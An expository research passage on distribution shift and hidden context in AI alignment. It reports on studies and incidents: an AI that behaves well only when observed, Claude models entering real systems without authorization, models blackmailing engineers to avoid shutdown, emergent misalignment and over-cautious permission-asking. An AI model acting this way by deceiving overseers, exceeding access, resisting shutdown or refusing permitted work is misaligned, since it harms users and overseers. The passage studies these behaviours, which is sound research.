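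*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) illustrates the difference with two AI gardeners whose owners want natural-looking gardens of native plants. Alpha has the wrong idea of beauty and proudly plants imported tulips in hexagons. Beta understands what its owner wants but prefers a plain field of grass, which takes less effort to maintain. It grows native flowers when the owner visits and goes back to grass afterward. Better communication or more varied training data might help Alpha, while detecting Beta's problem would require continuous monitoring or evaluations at unpredictable times.

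Young expresses this with mutual information, which measures in bits how much we can learn about one variable from another. Let A be the agent's goal, B its behavior and O whether someone is observing it. I(B;O|A) is the information that behavior and observation share once the goal is known, and it is close to zero for a system that behaves the same with or without an observer. It is 0 for Alpha, and 1 bit for Beta if someone observes Beta half the time and it always plants flowers when observed and grass otherwise.

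The measure alone does not identify deception. If owners visited only in summer, Alpha's choice of plants would also vary with observation, because plants vary with the season. A fair comparison changes only the signs of supervision. The story also poorly illustrates Young's further claim that the two failures can look alike to an observer, because Alpha's hexagons are in plain view and Beta's garden looks right during visits. An agent like the one in CoinRun is a better example, since its wrong goal and the right one produce the same behavior throughout training.

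Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, treats deception and distribution shift as separate threats. A model can fail under distribution shift without having deceived anyone, and a deceptive model can fail once its developers release it, without any large change in its surroundings. Jenner grants that a tiny shift would be enough for a model to detect that it is no longer in training, but adds that in principle deception does not require even that.

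One respondent answered that one can define deception as a kind of shift by treating the model as a fixed function whose inputs include its internal state and any randomness. Deception is then the case where an extremely small change in the input produces a very different output. Jenner agreed that this is technically correct but did not think it a good way to understand deception, because he expected deception and shift to need quite different solutions. The respondent agreed that the solutions would mostly differ but thought some general methods might handle both problems. For example, a system that consults a person before pursuing a different goal would do so whether the difference came from deception or from an honest error. Even so, the respondent thought it probably best to work on deception directly.

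The standard remedy for missing support is to add the missing cases to training. In CoinRun, developers could put the coin in new places and reward the agent for fetching it. The same remedy runs into a problem with deceptive alignment, because developers would need to reward good behavior in situations with s = 0, and rewarding behavior is itself a form of supervision. The training helps only if the model takes those situations to be unsupervised. Developers cannot tell whether it does from good behavior alone, because a deceptive model that recognized the supervision would also behave well.

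## Whether the target moved or a relevant fact was left out of the input

People who agree on every event in a failure can still disagree about whether the target moved, and much of that disagreement depends on what they count as the input. When the scheduling assistant kept booking restaurants for Alice during the pandemic, the failure was covariate shift if the input included the pandemic, and concept shift if the input was only her request.

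### An average over hidden contexts

Let x be the recorded input and c a hidden context, a fact that affects the right answer but is not part of x. By the rules of probability,

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(y|x,c), summed over the possible contexts c

The right answer for a given record is thus an average, in which each context counts in proportion to how often it accompanies that record. People may come to want something different in a particular context, which changes p(y|x,c). Or some contexts may become more common, which changes p(c|x) while the rule for each context stays the same. The total change is the sum of the two effects:

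p′(y|x) − p(y|x) = Σ [p′(c|x) − p(c|x)] p(y|x,c) + Σ p′(c|x) [p′(y|x,c) − p(y|x,c)]

The first sum comes from the contexts and the second from the rule. Someone who records only x and y observes the total of the two sums but cannot tell how much each contributes.

Widmer and Kubat's 1996 paper, *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, explains concept drift as the result of changes in a context that the input leaves out. "Mild weather", for instance, means something different in Siberia than in Central Africa. The paper also describes a program that learned to recognize overloaded computers in a cluster so that they could pass work to others. The program received only the lengths of the processor and disk queues, but what a given length meant depended on the mix of jobs, which the program could not observe.

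Widmer and Kubat's algorithms learn from a window of recent examples. One version shrinks the window by 20% when there are signs of a change, such as falling accuracy. A later version also stores its old rules and tries them again when the context seems to have changed. This works if contexts recur, since a rule for predicting winter weather will be useful again next winter. But they note that a learner cannot keep up if the right answer switches at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example. If a hidden switch caused those changes, including its position in the input would make the task trivial.

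### Consent or a new privacy rule

Suppose the calendar assistant's owners have always wanted it to share a colleague's calendar if the colleague has consented, and to decline otherwise. The assistant's input does not include whether the colleague has consented. In training, the colleague has consented in 95% of internal cases and 20% of external ones, so the intended rates of sharing are the same as before.

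Then employees become more protective of their time, and consent in internal cases falls to 30%. The identity gives an intended rate of 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30. The model still shares in 95% of these cases, so the average gap is 0.625, the same as after the new privacy rule.

For comparison, suppose that the privacy rule allows sharing only for certain purposes, even with the colleague's consent, and that consent stays at 95%.

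| Setting (internal requests) | Colleague has consented | Intended sharing with consent | Intended sharing without consent | Intended sharing overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 95% | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Consent falls | 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| New privacy rule | 95% | About 32% | 0% | 30% |

The last two rows have the same p(x) and p(y|x), so nobody can tell them apart from requests and right answers alone, however many examples they collect. Recording consent as well makes it possible to distinguish them. If consent fell, this is covariate shift in the larger input (x,c), because the right answer for each combination of request and consent has not changed. If the company adopted a new rule, it is still concept shift.

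The remedy depends on which change occurred. If consent fell and the old data record it, the old labels are still correct, and engineers can give internal examples with consent a weight of 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, and those without consent a weight of 0.70/0.05 = 14. Adding consent to the assistant's input is better, because an assistant that has learned the rule then needs no correction. After the privacy rule, about 68% of the old "share" labels for internal requests are wrong. Weighting by consent cannot correct them, because every old example with consent is labeled "share".

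The assistant in the example also had a fault before any shift. If it picks at random which 95% of internal requests to approve, it shares without consent in 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% of cases and declines despite consent in another 4.75%. It is therefore wrong 9.5% of the time, even though its average gap on these requests is zero. A sensible human assistant who did not know whether a colleague had consented would ask. If "ask the colleague" is among the possible answers, it may be the right one at both levels of consent, and then p(y|x) does not change.

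### What pooled ratings recover

The same averaging occurs in the human ratings behind RLHF. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the date, the standard the rater was applying or a passing error of judgment.

In the paper's main example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on ratings from its customers, who are mostly from high-income families. Most of these customers would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms the students who need it.

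If 80% of raters have high incomes, the pooled data show a 20% preference for the grant information. If the company then expands to schools where 60% of students have low incomes, the preference rises to 60%, although no student has changed their mind. This is concept shift if x contains only the question and the responses, but covariate shift if x also includes family income.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on such pooled data under the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. Here, a response's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to an alternative. The result holds given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of responses and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

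Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters prefer A to B. If the 60% falsely reported the order A, C, B, the average for B would fall to 40% and A would win. Raters may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences, and misreporting changes the labels while the target stays the same.

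According to a further theorem, no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons record which response a person prefers but not by how much. If the grant information is worth 10 points to each low-income student and −1 point to each high-income student, its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. If it is worth only 2 points to each low-income student, the comparisons are identical but the average is −0.4. The problem is milder when hidden context acts as similar random noise on every response, because the learned ranking then generally matches the ranking by average benefit.

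To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that produce a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single one. They then calculate

r² = variance between responses / (variance between responses + average variance within a response)

A low r² means that much of the variation in scores comes from something outside the input. One test used a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. For one type of model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness ratings, 0.77 on the harmlessness ratings and 0.53 on both together. For a second type, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both types had a lower r² when the ratings were combined, but their values differed so much on the same data that a single r² means little without a comparison.

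Mixing the two standards also made the reward model favor harmful responses more often. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of ratings preferred the harmful response to the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness. For the second type of model, which gives each response a range of scores, judging responses by the low end of the range reduced the rate to 13.4%, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness (66.2% instead of 68.2%). The improvement depended on using the low end, since the same model had a rate of 32.1% when responses were judged by its ordinary scores.

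The method can warn developers that the right answer depends on something they have not recorded. It does not identify the missing fact or predict how common each context will be after release.

### Claude models that mistook real systems for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

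If x is only the instruction to complete the exercise, the incidents are concept shift, because the same instruction permitted an action in a simulation but not on a real system. Whether the systems were real was the hidden context. If x also includes everything the models observed as they worked, the incidents may be covariate shift, because the input then contained evidence that the systems were real, and the rule against harming outsiders without permission never changed.

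Anthropic's first account was closer to the hidden-context reading. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, called the three incidents known at the time closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated. Anthropic revised this view in the September assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed on the basis of what they said.

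The new evidence mostly supports covariate shift. In the Claude Mythos 5 incident, researchers showed separate copies of the model each output it had received, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps. The evidence was in the input, and the model could interpret it correctly when it saw each output on its own.

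The copies had not seen the statement that everything was simulated, so part of this difference may be reasonable. But if each output doubled the odds that the systems were real, 14 independent outputs would overcome initial odds of 10,000 to 1 against. The outputs were not fully independent, since a detailed simulation could produce many of them, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the systems were real or simulated.

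Misreading the evidence does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. The researchers edited the record to make the signs that its target was real clearer, then reran the model from a point just before it committed to a harmful plan. The share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It reliably abandoned that route only when the record included an explicit statement that the system was live, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. When the researchers inserted a question at one point in the record, it estimated a 5% probability that its target was real. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered that estimate to between 1% and 2% without any new evidence.

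An internal research model's behavior depended more on whether it believed a company was real. In the original incident, it stopped when it recognized that the company was real. It stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from that point, but in every rerun that began with a statement in its own reasoning that the company was real. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. The model apparently had a suitable rule but usually misjudged whether the rule applied.

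For Claude Opus 4.7, the relevant fact was whether it had permission. After the incident, researchers cut off the record at various points, inserted questions and sampled the model's answers. When asked, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, but 75% of the time that it had authorization. Further evidence that the company was real hardly affected how often it engaged with the target (69% before and 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement consisted of actions that changed nothing. A direct message forbidding access reduced the rate to zero.

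The hidden-context reading fits Opus 4.7 best, because its prompt did not specify which systems were in scope. But nobody had given it permission to enter a real company's system, and whenever researchers asked who had, it conceded that its authorization did not extend that far. In all three incidents that Anthropic examined in depth, a fixed rule and the available input were enough to determine that the model should stop.

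The category of shift does not identify what caused the incidents. Anthropic attributes them to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of a task, and only the first concerns how a model interprets its input. The company also suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulations. In the notation above, p(simulated|x) was close to 1 in training even for realistic inputs. These conclusions rest on a few incidents, edited records and other language models' judgments of the results. METR, an independent evaluator, had not yet done its own investigation at the time of the assessment.

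Later tests could not fully settle how the models treat real systems. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only in runs where they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated. A simulated test can never include cases where the systems are real, so those cases are always outside the test distribution's support.

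One remedy is to make the right answer depend less on the hidden fact. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that test prompts set boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". Unlike the claim, which can be false, the instruction applies whether or not a connection exists, so p(y|x,c) is the same in both contexts and misjudging c matters less. In November, Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reported that stating the rules explicitly reduced attempts to get around them in a further Anthropic test. However, a reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing in the record, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it.

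### A taxonomy that separates the world from the observation

Reinforcement learning distinguishes the state of the world from what an agent observes of it, so hidden context has a natural place there. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, use this distinction to classify shifts by the part of the process that changed. For state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r, they write

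p(s,o,a,s′,r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s,o) p(s′|s,a) p(r|s,a,s′)

Each factor corresponds to one component: the starting state, the observation mechanism, the way the agent's policy is implemented, the dynamics of the environment, and the reward. Only the first state of an episode comes from the starting distribution, because the dynamics produce every later state.

One of their examples shows how a change can leave the distribution of observations the same. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera image is mirrored. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, but in the second case "left" means that it is on the right. Once the agent moves, the change can be detected because its movements appear mirrored.

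The table applies the taxonomy to this example and several others.

| Component that changes | Example | Does the right action for the same observation change? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, visible part | The coin in CoinRun is in a new place | No |
| Starting state, hidden part | Fewer colleagues have consented | Yes |
| Observation mechanism | The camera image is mirrored | Yes |
| Policy implementation | Lower numerical precision alters the agent's choices | No, only the behavior changes |
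| Dynamics | A delivery robot's brakes wear out, so it must brake earlier | Yes |
| Reward | The company adopts a privacy rule | Yes |

If x is the observation and y the right action, four of the six cases are concept shift, but people's wishes changed only in the last one. Changes in p(y|x) are therefore weak evidence that the target has moved. Changes in the reward component are also imperfect evidence, since a programming error can change the reward while people's wishes stay the same.

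Wibowo and colleagues' taxonomy is also narrower than the usual definition of dataset shift in that it excludes changes that arise only because the agent is learning. When a language model is over-optimized against a reward model, its responses change, and the reward model's inputs undergo covariate shift. Under the taxonomy, this would be an effect of training, because no component of the environment has changed.

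The taxonomy is most useful when an experimenter knows which component changed. Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to identify an unknown source of change from observed data. None of the studies they selected tests a change in the observation mechanism, the component that most directly accounts for differences between what an agent sees and what is true.

### What remains of concept shift

Adding the date to the input turns any concept shift into covariate shift. "Share" on Monday and "decline" on Tuesday then become right answers to different inputs. But this does not help the developer, because the training data contain no dates after release, and finding the right answers for those dates still takes new labels. Adding a fact helps only if the system can learn from training how the right answer depends on that fact. Consent meets this condition because the training data include colleagues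 who consented and colleagues who did not.

The norm now in force can sometimes be treated as an input too. Suppose a calendar assistant is trained on data from 200 companies, with each company's written privacy policy in the input. It could learn to read a policy and apply it, so a new policy would be another input of a familiar kind. If all the data came from one company with one policy, the assistant could not learn from it how a different policy should change its behavior.

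Unwritten norms are harder to include in the input. Widmer and Kubat mention that Beatles fans and the Depeche Mode generation had different ideas of a fashionable haircut. Recording a person's generation helps only if someone has already labeled haircuts by that generation's standard. For a new generation, developers have to ask its members which haircuts they like, which is the usual remedy for concept shift.

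Consent is a fact that the rule refers to, while a norm is the rule itself. A new privacy policy replaces the target "share when the colleague has consented", but not the higher-order target "follow the policy in force". Data cannot determine which target people intended. In the experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, the hidden context was a norm, the standard that each rater had been asked to apply.

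Developers cannot record every relevant fact. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 possible contexts for each kind of request, and many of these would have few or no training examples. Records can also be wrong, as was the statement about internet access in the Claude models' input. If a consent register is out of date, the difference between it and what colleagues now want becomes a new hidden context.

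Some disagreements would remain even with a complete and accurate record. If people have not agreed on the right answer, adding facts cannot supply it. People could also still disagree about whether a norm should count when the system helped create it, for example if they have grown used to assistants that spend their money without asking.

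## What experiments show about how aligned behavior fails in new settings

Some disputes about whether a target moved end once people agree on what counts as the input, but others depend on evidence. If most alignment failures are covariate shift on a fixed target, people should still agree on the right answer in the situations where a system fails. Failures should also become more common as situations differ more from the training data, and rarer with training on a wider range of situations.

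The CoinRun results fit these predictions. For large language models, it is harder to tell what training covered, and people may disagree about what the model should do.

### How far the influence of training reaches

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment with tests at several distances from the training data. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and the later training that makes it useful. The experiment used three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One learned from 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about AIs that face a choice and do what people would want. Another learned from the same number of documents about AIs that choose the harmful action. The third skipped midtraining.

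All three versions then received the same further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. They ended up with similar general abilities, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain differences in behavior.

The tests most similar to the documents were multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of scenarios. The version with good examples scored highest, followed by the version without midtraining and then the version with bad examples. The differences were smaller on slightly less similar questions, which were based on an AI safety textbook.

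Seven chat tests covered behavior such as deception, blackmail and breaking OpenAI's published rules. The version with good examples and the version with bad examples scored about the same on five of them. The version with good examples did better on blackmail, and the one with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In the agentic tests, where a model carries out a task instead of only answering, it could break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding problems. Averaged over these tests, the three versions did not differ significantly.

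The influence of midtraining therefore faded with distance, as the fixed-target account predicts. This does not mean that misbehavior became more common with distance. On every chat test, both midtrained versions scored at least as well as the one without midtraining. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may have made the subject more salient to the model, whichever choice the AIs in the documents made. The later reinforcement learning changed scores on the chat and agentic tests more than midtraining did. Each version came from a single run, and the tests differed in the kind of misbehavior they measured as well as in their distance from the documents.

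*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests models on the same scenarios in two settings. In the first, the model reads a user's instruction, some context and a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In the second, which covers 48 scenarios, the model sees no proposed action and has to carry out the task itself with simulated tools. All ten models stopped to ask the user less often when carrying out the task than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

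The instructions and the stakes were the same in both versions, so the right amount of asking was presumably the same too, which makes this covariate shift. Behavior can also change with the format of the question, as well as with the move from judgment to action. When Pochampally put the same questions to the models in five equivalent formats, the rate at which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for the most consistent model and 52.5 for the least consistent.

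Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, explain why a model's answers about hypothetical situations may be a poor guide to how it acts as an agent. A questionnaire might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in an office would get the same news in an email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and would have to notice it. The agent also has many more possible actions, gets feedback from its surroundings and processes information differently over a long task. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider it an open empirical question whether answers and actions still agree. They take as given the values a model should have, so their argument concerns a change in inputs, not in the target.

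Their point about actions also complicates the statistical description. Covariate shift assumes that both settings share the same set of possible answers. "No, I would not copy myself" is an answer to a question, while leaving a file alone is an action. To say that p(y|x) stayed the same, researchers first have to decide which actions correspond to which answers.

In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) changed the form of requests while keeping their meaning. They found that models often remained about as useful while giving harmful answers much more often.

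### Training data for agentic tasks

When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its feedback data on helpful and harmless behavior came from ordinary chats without agentic tool use. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that such data had been enough for models used mainly for chat but was not enough for agents. In simulated tasks, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

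The researchers considered three explanations for the misbehavior. The feedback data might have rewarded it by mistake, the rest of the training might have generalized badly, or the safety training might have had a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. They think the gap is largely responsible. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was tied to the Claude character. Further reinforcement learning also reduced the misbehavior, but should have increased it if the rewards were at fault.

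Training on the missing cases can narrow such a gap, but how much it helps can depend on the reasoning in the training responses. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They generated about 10,000 transcripts, set in scenarios much like the tests, in which an assistant passes up an unethical shortcut. Training on these reduced the model's average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses more often included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

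Both datasets covered the same kind of situation and showed the same choice, so coverage does not explain the difference between 15% and 3%. If y is the whole response rather than just the action, the better responses contained more information about the target. A bare refusal is consistent with many rules, including "avoid this particular trick", and an explanation can rule out some of them.

A third dataset consisted of chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma they face. Training on only 3 million tokens of these chats reduced misbehavior to about 1%, while reaching the same rate with test-like scenarios took about 85 million tokens. The quality of the answers mattered too, since the rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the values the company wants Claude to have.

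These results make "distance from training" harder to define. The advice chats involved no tools and put the user, not the AI, in the dilemma, yet they helped far more per token than scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Calling the chats close to the tests in some deeper sense explains little unless distance is measured independently of the results, because otherwise the same explanation would fit any outcome. Rarity in training is not a reliable substitute for such a measure, since in the curriculum-learning study, harm fell by almost the same proportion in rare categories as in common ones.

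Other results fit the predictions better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues widened the coverage of chat-based safety training by adding descriptions of tools and more varied instructions. Performance on the blackmail and sabotage tests then improved faster, although the training tasks never required the tools. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog still describes further failures in other simulated settings, such as agents that alter records or hide a code change.

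*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested 19 open-weight models on ToolEmu, which has 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky to carry out carelessly. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient without giving the amount, and one model chose 1,500 mg twice a day. All 19 models scored poorly on safety, including the four that Plaut went on to train, even though their developers had already given those four safety training. The models typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

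Plaut then trained those four models for safety on half the tasks, trained them again for helpfulness and tested them on the other half. He measured how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

A value of 0 means that the second round of training erased the gain from the first, and 1 means that it had no effect on that gain. The average for safety gains after helpfulness training was 0.84. When safety training came second, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived (0.11 or 0.04, depending on how far training could move the model). Plaut had expected helpfulness training to undo much of the safety training, as earlier studies of chat models had found.

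This fits the view that the models had lacked safety training for agentic tasks, and that such training can last. But the test tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks, so the result does not show how well the training generalizes to other tasks. Plaut also has not ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. Across all his training runs, models that became safer also became less helpful, with changes in one accounting for 77% of the variation in changes in the other. Whether a more cautious agent is better aligned depends on how much caution people want.

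### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on wrong data in one area can also change its behavior in others. In a study in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The model then wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of similar requests.

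The fine-tuned model also behaved differently in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers asked it open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had the original GPT-4o score the answers for harm. About 20% were misaligned, including some that claimed AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. When the researchers fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 in the same way, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

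Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. Neither dataset produced similar misalignment. The second comparison is especially informative because only the requests differed. Insecure code is a good answer for a teacher who wants an example of a flaw, but a bad one for a user who wants working software. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model generalizes from the assistant's apparent intent, and not just from the content of its answers.

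Emergent misalignment combines two changes. Between original training and fine-tuning, the labels for coding requests changed from safe code to insecure code. This is concept shift if the labels define the target, but not if the target is what people want from a coding assistant, which stayed the same. The second change is covariate shift, because the inputs changed from coding requests in fine-tuning to general questions in the test, while the right answers to those questions stayed the same.

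GPT-4o failed because it extended what it had learned from the wrong labels to questions those labels did not cover. Neither the new labels nor the general questions would lead us to expect this on their own. The new labels applied to coding requests, so we would expect only insecure code from them, and GPT-4o had answered the general questions without any misaligned responses before the fine-tuning.

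In these experiments, failures were less common on prompts further from the fine-tuning data. Asking for answers in the form of Python code, for example, raised the rate of misaligned responses. Models trained to continue number sequences with numbers such as 666 also gave more misaligned answers when the questions were formatted like the training data. Together with OpenAI's results, this suggests more generally that the influence of training data, good or bad, fades with distance. If so, failures become more common with distance only when the training labels are right.

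The two studies differ in how much bad data affected the model. OpenAI's harmful documents had little effect on chat and agentic tests, perhaps because they were stories about AIs rather than the model's own answers, or because so much training followed. Betley and colleagues describe other research in which a little further training on harmless examples, even from another domain, greatly reduced emergent misalignment. They also caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model would cause in practice.

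### Splitting a failure into an input part and a target part

When the inputs and the target both change, developers may want to know how much each contributes to a failure. In the calendar example, suppose that external requests rise from 10% to 50% and the company also adopts its new privacy rule. The model still shares in 95% of internal cases and 60% of external ones, but people now want 30% and 20%. The average gap rises from 0.04 to

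0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.525

One way to divide the increase of 0.485 is to make the changes one at a time. If the mix of requests changes first, the gap rises by 0.16, and the privacy rule then adds 0.325. If the rule changes first, the gap rises by 0.585, and the new mix of requests then reduces it by 0.10.

The rule adds more to the gap if it is applied first, because it affects only internal requests, which make up 90% of the old mix and 50% of the new one. The order also changes the sign of the new mix's effect. Before the rule, the model does worse on external requests than on internal ones (0.40 compared with 0), so a larger share of external requests increases the gap. After the rule, it does worse on internal requests (0.65 compared with 0.40), so the same change reduces the gap. Both calculations are correct, and the data give no reason to prefer either order.

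Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing between the two orders by measuring the change in the target on a third mix of inputs. This shared distribution, s(x), gives most weight to inputs that are common in both settings:

s(x) ∝ p(x) p′(x) / (p(x) + p′(x))

Let g(x) be the model's error on x under the old target and g′(x) its error under the new one. The total change in error is then the sum of three parts:

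- inputs, from training to shared: Σ s(x) g(x) − Σ p(x) g(x)
- target: Σ s(x) [g′(x) − g(x)]
- inputs, from shared to deployment: Σ p′(x) g′(x) − Σ s(x) g′(x)

In the calendar example, the shared distribution is about 79% internal and 21% external. The three parts are about 0.04, 0.52 and −0.07.

| Method | Change due to inputs | Change due to target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs change first | +0.160 | +0.325 |
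| Target changes first | −0.100 | +0.585 |
| Shared distribution | −0.031 | +0.516 |

The last row also depends on the choice of formula for s(x). If s(x) is proportional to the smaller of p(x) and p′(x), the target part becomes 0.542. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, but found in their experiments that the overall conclusions were not very sensitive to the formula.

If the first part is large, reweighting the old data may help. If the second is large, the model may need new labels or a missing feature, and if the third is large, it may need examples of the new inputs. In one test, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who had a job, deliberately leaving out education, which differs between that state and Maryland. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in p(y|x).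 Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, so education played the same role as consent in the calendar example.

In another test, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under was applied to the general population. The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to new inputs, and adding people of all ages to the training data raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too few of them, the first part of the drop was larger, and reweighting the data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

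The sizes of the input and target parts also depend on what is treated as the input. Cai and colleagues examined a method for classifying satellite images that trains a network to represent old and new images alike, although the right answer for the same representation can still differ between the two settings. Measured on these representations, the input part was smaller than with standard training, but the target part was much larger, so the method did no better overall.

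The method compares one unchanged model in two settings, so it cannot break down the difference between GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. It also requires some correct answers from the new setting. For a census, these are facts about who has a job, while for an AI assistant they are judgments about what people want.

### Whether people agree on the new cases

Most alignment experiments do not collect such judgments. The researchers decide in advance what counts as good behavior and apply the same standard in every setting. The part of any failure due to a change in the target is therefore zero by construction, so the results cannot show whether the target changed.

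| Study | What determines the right answer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answer keys, written rules and grading by language models |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Scenarios in which blackmail, sabotage or framing someone counts as a failure |
| Plaut | Language models that score each attempt, using a list of risks written in advance |
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o's ratings of how harmful each answer is |

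This is reasonable for some failures. Few people would want an assistant to blackmail someone, and in the Anthropic incidents nobody had authorized the models to enter real companies' systems. It is less clear how often an agent should interrupt its user to ask for permission.

Using human raters does not necessarily solve the problem. For *SpecEval* (2025), three people judged whether each response complied with a statement in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. They were to consider only the statement, not whether they wanted the behavior it required. Their agreement was low by Cohen's kappa, which the researchers attribute to the fact that most responses complied. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

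κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each mark 95% of responses as compliant, they will agree 90.5% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 92% of the time, kappa is still only about 0.16. A low kappa here is therefore weak evidence that people disagree about the rules, and a high kappa would not show that they endorse the rules.

*DelegationBench* comes closer to measuring what people want. Three computer science students independently decided what the assistant should do in each of 156 scenarios. All three agreed in 79 scenarios, two agreed in 70, and all three chose differently in 7. Their agreement was limited but better than chance, since they were unanimous in about half the scenarios and would have been unanimous in about a quarter if they had chosen at random between acting and asking for permission.

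The scenarios in each of 12 pairs differed only in whether the user had requested the action. In one pair, the user asked the assistant either to move a meeting or only to check the calendar for conflicts, and the assistant could move the meeting in both cases. The models' rates of acting were 78.3 to 100 percentage points lower when the user had not requested the action. The share of students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and most students still favored acting in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases. If the designers had labeled every unrequested action as wrong, the models would have seemed well aligned on these cases, but by the students' majority view they were often too cautious.

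Three of the models followed explicit written rules almost perfectly when Pochampally provided them, with accuracy between 97.3% and 100%. A general inability to follow rules therefore does not explain why their choices differed from the students'. Some of the differences may come from unfamiliar inputs, but others occur where people have no common rule for the model to learn.

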